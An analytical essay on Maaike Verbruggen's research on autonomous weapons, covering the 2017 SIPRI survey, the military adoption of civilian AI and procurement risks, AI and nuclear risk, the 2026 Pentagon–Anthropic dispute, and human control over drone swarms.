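# Maaike Verbruggen on military AI, autonomous weapons and arms control

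## Verbruggen's career and the 2017 SIPRI survey of autonomous weapons

Maaike Verbruggen is a Dutch researcher on emerging military technology, military innovation and arms control. Much of her work concerns autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that armed forces hope to build into them. When she entered the field in 2016, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing such weapons for three years without an agreed definition, and most governments were still trying to understand what the technology could do. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) gave them an inventory of what already existed. Her later writing on civilian technology, drone swarms and the review of new weapons addresses questions that the survey raised.

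Verbruggen studied history and sociology at Radboud University in Nijmegen, then peace and conflict studies at the University of Oslo. According to her staff biography at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and armaments, she interned at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Dutch foreign ministry and SIPRI itself. SIPRI hired her as a research assistant in April 2016. Her co-author Vincent Boulanin led SIPRI's project on autonomy.

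In November 2017 she left for doctoral research at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Her subject is what enables and obstructs military innovation in AI, according to *Maaike Verbruggen*, a profile from the university's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS). She belonged to the university's Brussels School of Governance from February 2021 until the end of 2023, according to *Maaike Verbruggen*, an entry in the Belgian research directory researchportal.be. For 2020 and 2021, VUB lists her articles on drone swarms, AI in military procurement and lethal autonomous weapons, and her chapter in a SIPRI volume on nuclear risk in South Asia.

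### Autonomy and the debate in Geneva

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention, using sensors and software that respond to its surroundings. Sensors collect data, software interprets it and selects an action, and motors or weapons carry the action out. The software may follow a very simple rule, as in a landmine that detonates if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A long-range air-to-air missile has a goal and uses a mathematical model of its surroundings to calculate an efficient route to its target. In both cases, programmers have decided beforehand what the machine will respond to or aim for.

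Autonomy is easier to build when engineers can state the task mathematically and predict the environment. A drone or an unmanned boat can steer itself with fairly simple software because open sky and open water contain few obstacles. Even much better software fails on a city street, because nobody can model in advance everything that might happen there.

The survey applies the term "autonomous" to single functions rather than to whole weapons. A drone may take off, navigate and land autonomously but leave every shot to a pilot. The survey describes the human role with three labels from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. Even then, people have chosen the place,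 time and kind of target. Human control, meaning the extent to which people influence the outcome of a mission, therefore covers more than the decision to fire.

Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. By October 2017, 19 states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban. Most other states said they were not ready to discuss one. Some participants looked for common ground in "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for the human role in selecting and attacking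 targets, but they disagreed about what it meant.

Differing definitions of autonomous weapons caused much of the trouble. The United States counted any weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross used similar terms. The United Kingdom reserved the label for a system capable of understanding "higher-level" intent and direction. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles meets the American definition, but nothing in the SIPRI survey comes close to meeting the British one. A government could therefore accept a ban based on the British definition without giving up any weapon it owned.

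### What the dataset contained

The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the survey, which took a year. By April 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen had recorded 381 military systems with at least one autonomous function. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. Boulanin and Verbruggen included unarmed robots because armies might later arm them.

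They concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries and worked from open sources: industry guides, company websites, press reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system, which was often difficult, and graded the reliability of each entry. They describe the dataset as incomplete, so its proportions can't be used to estimate the makeup of the world's arsenals. Open sources also contain more about what a weapon can do by itself than about when that ability is used, because manufacturers have good reason to advertise it and armed forces seldom publish their rules for switching it on.

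The survey excludes guided munitions, which are missiles, torpedoes and bombs that correct their own course towards a target, because cataloguing them would have been a study in itself.

Movement was the most common autonomous function. Of 336 mobile systems, 277 could direct their own motion in some way, though most of those with autonomous navigation only followed coordinates that an operator had entered. Targeting came second, with 154 systems. The survey sorted these by what their software did.

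| Role of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can engage targets without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Finds and selects targets, but a person decides on the attack | 50 |
| Aids the operator; unclear whether it can also attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others; system unarmed, or in one case of unknown status | 24 |

The lists in the report's appendix also add up to 49 designs: 19 air defence systems, 17 systems that protect vehicles, three sentry guns, nine loitering weapons and one experimental British combat drone, the Taranis. The air defence and vehicle protection systems, nearly three-quarters of the total, are meant to stop incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. Fewer than 49 of the designs were in service, since five of the nine loitering weapons were cancelled projects. Two of the three sentry guns could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over,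 so their place on the list is doubtful.

### How the software recognises a target

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and still worked on the same principle in 2017. Engineers store the signatures of certain target types in a library. A sensor picks up a radar return, a heat image or a sound, and the software compares it with the stored signatures. If several objects match, fixed criteria determine which comes first. The software usually recognizes tanks by their shape and height, missiles by their speed or radio emissions, and submarines by their noise. It cannot add new signatures to its library after launch.

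This works as long as the object stands out from its background and looks much as it did when the engineers made the template. Rain or fog alters what reaches the sensor, and clutter hides part of the target or surrounds it with similar objects. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a 2011 review by J. Ratches in *Optical Engineering*, report that the software performs reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections increase significantly in bad weather or clutter.

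More examples would have helped, since developers had to train and test the software on each target against many backgrounds and in many kinds of weather. Such data were scarce, especially for human targets, and governments often kept what they had secret. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, might help a system tell a tank from a school bus. But engineers could not predict how a trained network would react to input unlike its training data. In 2017 the use of machine learning for target recognition was still experimental.

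Matching a target also does not satisfy most of the legal requirements for an attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in attack. Software that recognises a radar cannot establish whether civilians are standing beside it. The systems in the survey could not recognise surrender either, except for a South Korean sentry robot, since retired, that could reportedly detect raised arms.

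### Weapons that defend

Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017, at least 89 countries had such systems.

The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, uses three simple checks to identify a threat. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. An aircraft crossing at a distance fails the second check. If an object passes all three, the system treats it as a threat, and in automatic mode the gun can open fire. Guns of this kind generally engage the most imminent threat first. The crew can adjust the speed limits, supervise the engagement and stop it. The task suits a machine because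 an incoming missile has a distinctive speed and course, the sea around a warship is fairly empty, and a person would often react too late.

Human supervision can also fail. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had reportedly registered correctly that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers fired because they were under stress and already believed that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them. The case challenges the view that having a person in the loop is a sufficient safeguard.

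Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles much as the Phalanx defends ships, but they react far faster. They detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and destroy or divert it. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, a system can intercept one launched from within 10 metres. No crew could approve a shot that quickly, so all 17 models in the dataset detect and engage targets without human input once someone has turned them on. Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks carried the Trophy system, than in Lebanon in 2006. The United States pioneered the technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly because many of these systems fire explosive rounds that endanger nearby soldiers and civilians.

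Robotic sentry guns raise harder questions because they target people. They detect human beings by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The SIPRI survey found only three models, one Israeli and two South Korean. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot without an operator. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, every customer used that mode.

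### Loitering weapons and the question of offence

A loitering weapon is a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In 2017, people steered most of them by remote control. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational models, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets unaided after launch: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K.

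The Harpy is the oldest. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, when it had used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles against air defences with great success. Before launch, people set the area in which it may attack and the type of target. The weapon flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, turns on a seeker that detects radar emissions, and searches for up to about two hours. If it finds a matching radar, it dives and explodes without anyone confirming the individual target. Because a transmitting radar can be identified by its emissions, the Harpy avoids the most difficult part of target recognition. Newer related weapons can also work with an operator who watches through a camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Their fully autonomous mode appeared to be for use against air defences only. When Azerbaijan used the Harop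 against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting a bus full of volunteers among other targets, it reportedly kept an operator in the loop.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany also worked on loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, but cancelled them all, partly because of cost, technical problems and unease about autonomy. The US Air Force, for example, was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

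From this material the authors concluded that loitering weapons were the only "offensive" type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with their chapter on guided munitions. The great majority of these munitions home in on a target that a person has picked, but the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can instead be given an area to search for armoured vehicles. It looks for a match by radar, reportedly rejecting buses and cars, and needs no further approval after launch. The authors compare it to a loitering weapon and call it the only operational munition of its kind, yet their appendix lists Norway's Naval Strike Missile, which also searches an area for a type of target, as complete and in use by three countries. The conclusion about offensive weapons therefore holds for the classes in the dataset but not for everything the report describes.

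### Why armed forces wanted autonomy, and what held them back

The report acknowledges that its account of motives relies heavily on American documents, because the United States was the only country with a published military strategy on autonomy. In 2015 it had made AI and autonomy central to its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to preserve military superiority through new technology. Analysts in Russia and China were studying the plan closely, but the report found no declared arms race yet.

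Military planners expected autonomous machines to react faster than people, work without tiring, and operate deep under water or where an enemy jams communications. They thought autonomy might also allow large groups of cheap drones to act together, and they hoped it would save on staff. Keeping a single surveillance drone on continuous watch took rotating crews of 30 people and another 80 to manage and process the data, and a US Air Force study suggested that letting one pilot control several aircraft could cut personnel by half or more. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubted that the savings would be so simple, because an air force that needs fewer pilots may need more engineers, new training and more expensive testing.

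The 2017 SIPRI survey put technology first among the obstacles to autonomy in weapons. Autonomous functions worked in situations that programmers had foreseen, but an enemy tries to create other situations with decoys, false signals and cyberattacks. Existing test methods could certify only low levels of autonomy. Human supervision was a weak remedy, because people who trust a system stop checking it, people who distrust it override it without cause, and people who watch passively cannot grasp a crisis in time. After two friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air defence system in Iraq in 2003, the American general in charge asked how anyone could stay vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

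The law also limited the use of autonomous weapons, because IHL forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can estimate the number of casualties, but the value of the advantage depends on judgement and changes with circumstances. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that commanders could set cautious limits before launch. Those limits would remain valid only if the weapon stayed within a restricted area for a restricted time. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that, with the technology of 2017, unsupervised attacks could be lawful only in a limited number of circumstances, typically against predetermined targets in static, uncluttered places.

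Other resistance came from inside the armed forces. In one survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. A 2015 public opinion poll of 1,002 people in 49 countries found 67 per cent in favour of banning all LAWS, but a separate American study found that support for the weapons rose when respondents feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Financial constraints and procurement rules also slowed adoption, as did the difficulty of bringing in technology from civilian companies, which led the field.

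Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore expected slow, incremental change. They thought only a drastic shift in global security and a major war between modern militaries could speed it up significantly. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started roughly that kind of war. Hoijtink and Jaarsma (2025) wrote in *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them* that weaponised AI had become a reality as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza unfolded. This is consistent with the forecast but does not establish that war caused the change. It also does not specify which offensive weapons now select their own targets. The claim that only loitering weapons do so dates from 2017 and may no longer hold.

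## How civilian AI reaches the military and what slows it

People on both sides of the debate about LAWS say that civilian companies are inventing the technology that will make such weapons possible. Supporters of a ban conclude that states must act quickly, while opponents conclude that a ban would be impractical because the same technology has so many peaceful uses. SIPRI (2016) reported that several delegations in Geneva feared a new protocol on LAWS would harm civilian innovation.

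In *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, an article in *Global Policy*, Verbruggen (2019) argued that armed forces find civilian technology harder to obtain and use than both camps in the debate assume. Civilian research expands what is technically possible, but it does not automatically produce major advances in LAWS or spread them quickly.

### The civilian lead

Verbruggen did not dispute that civilian firms were ahead. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had traced that lead partly to consumer electronics. Smartphones made chips, batteries, cameras and motion sensors better and cheaper. Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor for a video game console, gave robot builders a good, affordable 3-D scanner.

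Differences in research spending widened the gap between the civilian and defence sectors. Five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion on research and development, according to the research firm Capital Alpha Partners. Microsoft and Toyota each spent more than twice that in a single year. Defence contractors seldom invest heavily until armed forces tell them what they want, and military leaders had sent mixed signals about autonomy.

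Civilian engineers also had an easier job. A hotel robot works in a building that its makers can map beforehand, and nobody there is trying to deceive it. Google's self-driving car, which many people regarded as the height of autonomy, could not recognise a traffic light by itself. Some of the civilian lead therefore came from working on easier problems, and that part is of little help on a battlefield. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected defence companies to remain essential because armed forces could rarely adopt commercial autonomous technology without modifying it.

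### Obtaining the technology

Verbruggen's 2019 article uses theories of technology transfer to explain how AI moves from civilian laboratories to armed forces. The first obstacles are commercial. Military procurement, the process by which armed forces specify, buy and accept equipment, is slow and bureaucratic, and many companies find that governments spend too little to justify the effort. The 2017 SIPRI report adds that defence customers demand more rights over a company's technology than large civilian firms want to give up.

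The civilian and military sectors also have few social ties, so engineers have little chance to learn what soldiers need. The two sectors innovate differently as well. Boulanin and Verbruggen had noted a similar contrast within civilian industry. Software companies try out new technology early because a crash on a mobile phone does little harm, while carmakers and aircraft manufacturers are more cautious because their failures can kill people. An army buying weapons has good reason to be just as cautious, even when the product comes from a software company.

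Many civilian engineers are also unwilling to work for the military. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used machine learning to analyse drone video. Google's management agreed to take part, but after thousands of employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew the contract. Verbruggen concludes that managers who are willing to work with the military cannot count on their staff to go along. Project Maven, however, continued with other contractors after Google withdrew.

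### Turning a product into a weapon

An armed force that obtains civilian software still has to adapt it. Verbruggen wrote that developers cannot simply "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". The software must meet military standards, and it needs training data that are hard to gather and label because war follows few regular patterns. Some functions of a weapon have no civilian counterpart, so developers have to build them from scratch.

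Adapting civilian AI for military use can take a lot of work. Suppose a company sells software that recognises vehicles in pictures from traffic cameras, and an army wants to use it in an anti-tank loitering weapon. The company has trained its model on millions of pictures of cars and lorries, but the army needs one that can recognise tanks from above, through a heat camera, under camouflage netting and among wrecks. Few such pictures exist, and people who know the vehicles must label them. The model then has to run on a small computer inside the weapon, without a connection to a data centre, and keep working despite vibration, cold and jamming. It must also cope with enemy decoys, which are not a problem for traffic cameras.

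Even if the adapted model passes all these tests, it only labels part of an image "tank". The traffic product does not determine whether the tank is already burnt out, whether civilians are standing next to it, which of several tanks to attack or when to break off the attack. The army or a defence contractor has to develop those functions, or leave the decisions to a person, and then test the whole weapon, of which the civilian model is now a small part.

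The example also suggests a limit to the argument, because someone content with a crude weapon can skip most of this work. Boulanin and Verbruggen warned in 2017 that armed groups could buy cheap robots with advanced autonomous functions and weaponise them. The obstacles Verbruggen describes slow weapons that meet a professional military's standards, but offer much less protection against improvised ones.

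### Israel, China and the prospects for regulation

Verbruggen noted that most research on the subject concerned the United States, and that cooperation between civilian companies and the military varies greatly between countries. It is relatively straightforward in Israel, where military service is compulsory and, by her account, 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans. Engineers and officers therefore share an understanding of what forces need. The Times of Israel's *Startups operate at the same tempo as the battlefield* describes a more recent example, Kela Technologies, which veterans founded after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Kela helps the military integrate commercial technology into its systems. The market for this service suggests that personal ties make cooperation easier but leave much of the technical work undone.

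The line between public and private is less clear in China than in the United States. Under a policy of "civil–military fusion", the armed forces, universities and industry develop technology together and share it. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish in 2017 how far the Chinese government meant to use its AI investments for military purposes. In 2025 Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul argued that China was rapidly bringing civilian innovation into its armed forces, according to *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The obstacles that Verbruggen identified are therefore least reliable in slowing the military adoption of civilian AI in China, the country American planners worry about most.

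She was nevertheless optimistic about regulation. She argued that civilian products do not inevitably become weapons and that "effective governance is thus within reach". Her argument weakens the case that a ban would be impractical, because governments could regulate the conversion of civilian technology for military use and leave civilian research alone. The 2017 SIPRI report had already recommended that any controls focus on the late stages of development, when military and civilian products diverge. Her argument also weakens the case for urgency, but less so, because theories of technology transfer can be used to identify obstacles but not to predict how long they will delay a weapon.

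### The danger of buying too early

Slow procurement at least gives armed forces time to find out whether a product works. In *AI & Military Procurement*, an article for the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, Verbruggen (2020) warned them against fielding AI before knowing whether it works.

In her account, AI did well at narrow tasks where people can usually agree on the right answer, such as image recognition and translation. It did poorly at judgements, such as what counts as hate speech, and worst at predicting social outcomes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had called products sold for such purposes "AI snake oil". Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found that software for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime did no better than people with no expertise in criminal justice. Buyers have difficulty detecting weak software of this kind, because it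 is much harder to see whether a prediction program works than whether a tank does.

Verbruggen's first concern was complacency, which the 2017 survey had already listed as a weakness of human supervision. The European Union was developing AI lie detectors for border control on the theory that people everywhere express the same six basic emotions in similar ways. A large review of the research contradicted this, finding that the same expression can reflect different emotions, depending on the person and the situation. Guards who trusted such software could turn away or detain innocent travellers, or miss a real threat.

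Software can also make bad recommendations because it measures a substitute for the quality that matters. The United States was experimenting with AI to assess candidates for Marine Corps special operations. Verbruggen compared this with a civilian recruitment program that had identified being called Jared and having played lacrosse as signs of a good employee. Both were probably proxies for gender and social background. A military that relied on such a program could reject strong candidates, especially from under-represented groups.

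Her third concern was that soldiers would change their behaviour to get better scores from a machine without improving what the scores should measure. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. Some borrowers, for instance, open several lines of credit to raise their credit rating. The US military was developing an augmented-reality system that tracked soldiers' eyes, hands and voices during training to find their weaknesses. If its measures were poor, soldiers who adapted to them could become less effective or less safe.

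Verbruggen thought armed forces might buy such products anyway because of media hype, fear of falling behind rivals and Silicon Valley's habit of overpromising. She advised them to identify a problem before asking whether AI could solve it, to employ people who understand AI well enough to question sellers, and to fund research into new ways of verifying autonomous systems.

Her technical assessment dates from 2020, before armed forces began buying general-purpose language models, and AI has since improved much faster than most experts then expected. But better software does not remove the dangers she described. A good record may even make users more complacent, and soldiers can adjust what they do to get a better score, however advanced the program that calculates it.

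### How ordinary military AI affects nuclear risk

Careless adoption of AI could matter for nuclear weapons even when a military doesn't put AI into the weapons themselves. Verbruggen argued this in "The extensive role of artificial intelligence in military transformation", a chapter in Topychkanov's edited volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). The volume concerns South Asia, but her chapter deals mainly with the United States and its European allies. The chapter describes AI as a general-purpose technology that militaries were building into almost every kind of system, including new nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. France and the United States had said that all nuclear missions would have people on board for the time being.

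Much of the danger she saw came from non-nuclear systems. Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after an attack, which states protect largely by hiding their weapons. AI can find submarines by combining data from many sensors, and it can search satellite images for mobile missile launchers. More precise targeting might then allow conventional weapons to destroy hardened launchers that previously only a nuclear weapon could. A government may be tempted to strike first because it believes it can eliminate an enemy's nuclear forces, or may use its own because it fears losing them.

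AI could also leave leaders less time to think. Planning software sped up the deployment of American forces in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and faster preparations give civilian leaders less chance to intervene. Convincing fake satellite images could mislead commanders and provoke public demands for retaliation. Some satellites carry communications for both conventional and nuclear forces, so the victim of a limited cyber or electronic attack on them might fear an attempt to disable its nuclear command and respond with nuclear weapons.

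Verbruggen did not treat every application as destabilising. She saw no sign that AI would improve air defences enough to change relations between nuclear powers. The possible outcomes she describes each depend on technical success and on how leaders react when frightened, and the chapter does not estimate how likely they are. Topychkanov reported that the contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, in the foreseeable future. India and Pakistan had few military applications of AI at the time.

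Later work supports her emphasis on conventional weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that non-nuclear weapons with AI could target nuclear command systems, and that they give technologically limited states new ways to threaten stronger opponents. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's commentary *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that AI in Indian and Pakistani conventional forces is already changing how a crisis could escalate, although AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in the region.

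### Which barriers had fallen by 2026

The commercial barriers have weakened most since 2019. Companies that once saw little reason to pursue defence work now compete for it. Google promised after the Maven protests not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes an industry that lobbies governments to buy faster. OpenAI has stressed the need for the United States to stay ahead of China. The defence technology firms Palantir and Anduril began forming a consortium in 2024 to challenge established contractors.

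Governments have changed their procedures too. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using contracts that bypass the usual federal purchasing rules. In 2024 the United Kingdom set limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. The American F-35 combat aircraft, by comparison, took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from first concept to first delivery. The new deadlines show what governments want, but do not prove that working systems arrive on time.

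Ukraine is better evidence that adoption can be fast. Short of tanks and artillery, it turned to cheap drones, and early in the war it bought and adapted commercial models or received them from partners. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine has used drones that can carry out part of an attack autonomously. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, which brings together soldiers, developers and investors and helps them test new equipment in operations. Military units can now buy more than 1,000 products directly through its online marketplace.

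This challenges Verbruggen's expectation of slow diffusion, but it also fits her explanation of the delay. The war brought Ukrainian engineers and soldiers into the close contact that she had found missing elsewhere. It also created demand for drones cheap enough to lose, which need not meet the standards of a combat aircraft that must last for decades. Adaptation was still necessary, because an enemy can find a countermeasure to new software within months. Goussac and Boulanin caution that there is too little precise information to judge how much AI has contributed on the battlefield.

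The barriers to using AI well have lasted longer. Goussac and Boulanin explain that traditional procurement is designed for finished products with fixed requirements, whereas developers keep retraining and updating AI. Tests reveal only some of the ways a machine-learning system may fail, and engineers often cannot tell why it produced a particular result. Buyers must therefore wait for better evidence or accept a different standard of proof. The study finds that it remains unclear how the Pentagon applies its own rules on testing and ethics when it shortens the timetable.

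Armed forces also still lack the informed buyers that Verbruggen called for in 2020. In a 2025 SIPRI essay, Netta Goussac wrote that armed forces were short of staff who understood AI. Letting units choose their own products reduces red tape, but may mean nobody with the right knowledge examines a seller's claims. Buying a finished product saves time but gives the military less control over its design and testing. Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of the technology that Brave1 funds or markets, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works.

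### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Resistance to military work has continued since 2018, when Google's employees opposed a contract that their managers wanted, but in 2026 it came from a company itself. Anthropic, which already worked for the Pentagon, refused to allow two uses of Claude and sought assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions on grounds of national security.

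When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported that the company received two letters on 4 March 2026, each under a different law. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the ruling rested on free speech, because the government had acted in response to the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude.

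On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk under the law. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

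The dispute supports Verbruggen's point that armed forces cannot take the cooperation of civilian companies for granted. It also shows, as the Maven protests did not, that a government can penalise a supplier for setting conditions. But the designation also restricts the Pentagon's access to technology that it had chosen to buy. The legal outcome may still change. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote on 20 November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

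## Human control over drone swarms

Armed forces that buy thousands of cheap drones still need people to fly them. A swarm would need fewer operators, because its drones coordinate with one another while one person directs the group. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) examined how much control that person would have. She wrote the paper for a think-tank network funded by the European Union (EU), and drew on swarm robotics, an engineering field that had little contact with military swarm projects.

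Like the 2017 SIPRI survey, the paper covers unarmed systems as well as armed ones. A surveillance swarm can supply the information that leads to a deadly attack.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is a group of systems that communicate and coordinate with each other to pursue a common goal. Experts have not agreed on a definition, but *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives a similar one that allows for swarms of as few as two robots.

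Coordination, more than numbers, makes a group of drones a swarm. If a hundred drones fly pre-programmed routes and one crashes, the other 99 continue as before and its job is left undone. In a swarm, another drone can take over. Verbruggen calls attacks by many drones without such coordination "proto-swarms".

European armed forces have long preferred quality to quantity, and their weapons have become so expensive that most countries can afford only a few. Swarms of cheap drones could let them field large numbers again. A commander could enlarge a swarm, give it different missions and still complete a mission after losing some of the drones. Possible uses include overwhelming air defences, surrounding warships and searching large areas. But cheap drones have weaker sensors, radios and processors, which makes it harder for an operator to know what is happening.

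### Four command structures

Suppose ten drones have to search a valley for a radar. Under centralised control, a single leader assigns each drone a strip of the valley. Under hierarchical coordination, the leader divides the valley among several subordinate leaders, which divide their parts among the drones below them.

Both structures have a central planner, which can find a good-enough solution quickly and makes the swarm's behaviour easier to plan in advance. However, the planning takes a lot of computation, and commands are slow to reach every drone. An enemy who destroys the leader may disable the swarm. Hierarchies add further delay because reports must pass through several layers.

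The other two structures have no central planner. In coordination by consensus, the drones divide the work by voting or by auction. For example, each drone might calculate how long it needs to reach each strip, and the drone with the shortest time takes that strip. In emergent coordination, nothing allocates the strips. Each drone reacts to those around it, perhaps by moving away from any that come too close, and the group spreads out over the valley. This behaviour is called emergent because it arises from interactions between the drones and is not programmed into any one of them. UNIDIR compares it to jazz musicians responding to one another.

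Swarms without a planner best withstand jamming and losses, but they are also the hardest for people to control. They are easier to enlarge, need less bandwidth and can find new solutions to a problem. But each drone acts only on what it can detect nearby. People struggle to tell how close the drones are to a consensus, and emergent behaviour is even harder to predict.

Many roboticists would not call the two centralised structures swarms. Verbruggen included them because policy debates usually do.

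### Four ways to steer a swarm

An operator can control a swarm by switching between sets of algorithms that engineers prepared beforehand. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing "playbooks" of such tactics, and Verbruggen expected them to become the most common method on the battlefield. Their weakness is that they contain only what the designers foresaw. In this respect they resemble the Patriot air defence system. According to her paper, Patriot crews choose from pre-programmed modes and so depend more on the designers' intentions than commanders of the Aegis system, who write a set of rules for each mission.

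An operator can get finer control by changing an algorithm's parameters, such as the minimum distance between drones, the radius of the swarm or the "personality" that influences how a drone votes. A small change in every drone can produce a very different pattern in the swarm. Because the result is hard to foresee, engineers mostly set parameters during development.

Operators can also direct selected drones and rely on the others to respond to those drones. They may send the selected drones occasional messages or steer them continuously, but continuous steering requires constant updates on the state of the swarm and a link with little or no delay.

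Finally, an operator can alter the environment the drones react to, usually by adding virtual objects. Digital "pheromones" signal whether drones should explore an area further, beacons direct drones within range, and simulated predators drive drones away. The operator must thoroughly understand how the swarm will respond, so this method does not suit beginners.

Most of these methods are indirect because no single machine can receive an order for the whole swarm. An operator who wants a ring of drones around a ship can change their spacing, move a leader or place a virtual attractor beside the ship, but the ring forms only if the drones react as expected. Playbooks let the operator select a behaviour by name, but engineers usually create that behaviour by trial and error, adjusting the algorithms until the group does what they want. Success in tests does not guarantee that the behaviour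 will work elsewhere.

Armed forces may accept this loss of direct control deliberately. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study focused on the United States, Hälterlein (2025) describes a move towards looser command, intended to gain the benefits of emergence while limiting its risks.

### Why operators lose track

Each added drone makes a swarm harder to follow because the number of possible combinations of the drones' states grows exponentially, which engineers call the state space explosion. As an illustration that is not from Verbruggen's paper, suppose each drone is always in one of four states: searching, moving, attacking or returning. Two drones then have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states, and *n* drones have 4ⁿ. Ten drones have about one million joint states, and 20 have about one trillion.

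An operator who wants to know only how many of the 20 drones are in each state still has 1,771 possibilities to consider. That count leaves out which drones are close to one another, and in an emergent swarm a drone's neighbours influence what it does next. Research that Verbruggen cites found that operators often judge a swarm by its physical appearance, which does not always show how well it is performing. They therefore have difficulty predicting what a command will do. Automating more of the work can add to the problem, because operators with too little to do also lose track of what the swarm is doing.

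Communication adds to the problem, because live updates from every drone in a large swarm require a lot of bandwidth and sending them through a leader takes time. Schoernig and Sauer (2025), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a teaching unit on arms control, explain that a signal can take seconds to reach a remotely controlled aircraft, not counting the time the operator needs to understand the situation and make a decision. Such delays weaken human control and also give armed forces a reason to reduce it.

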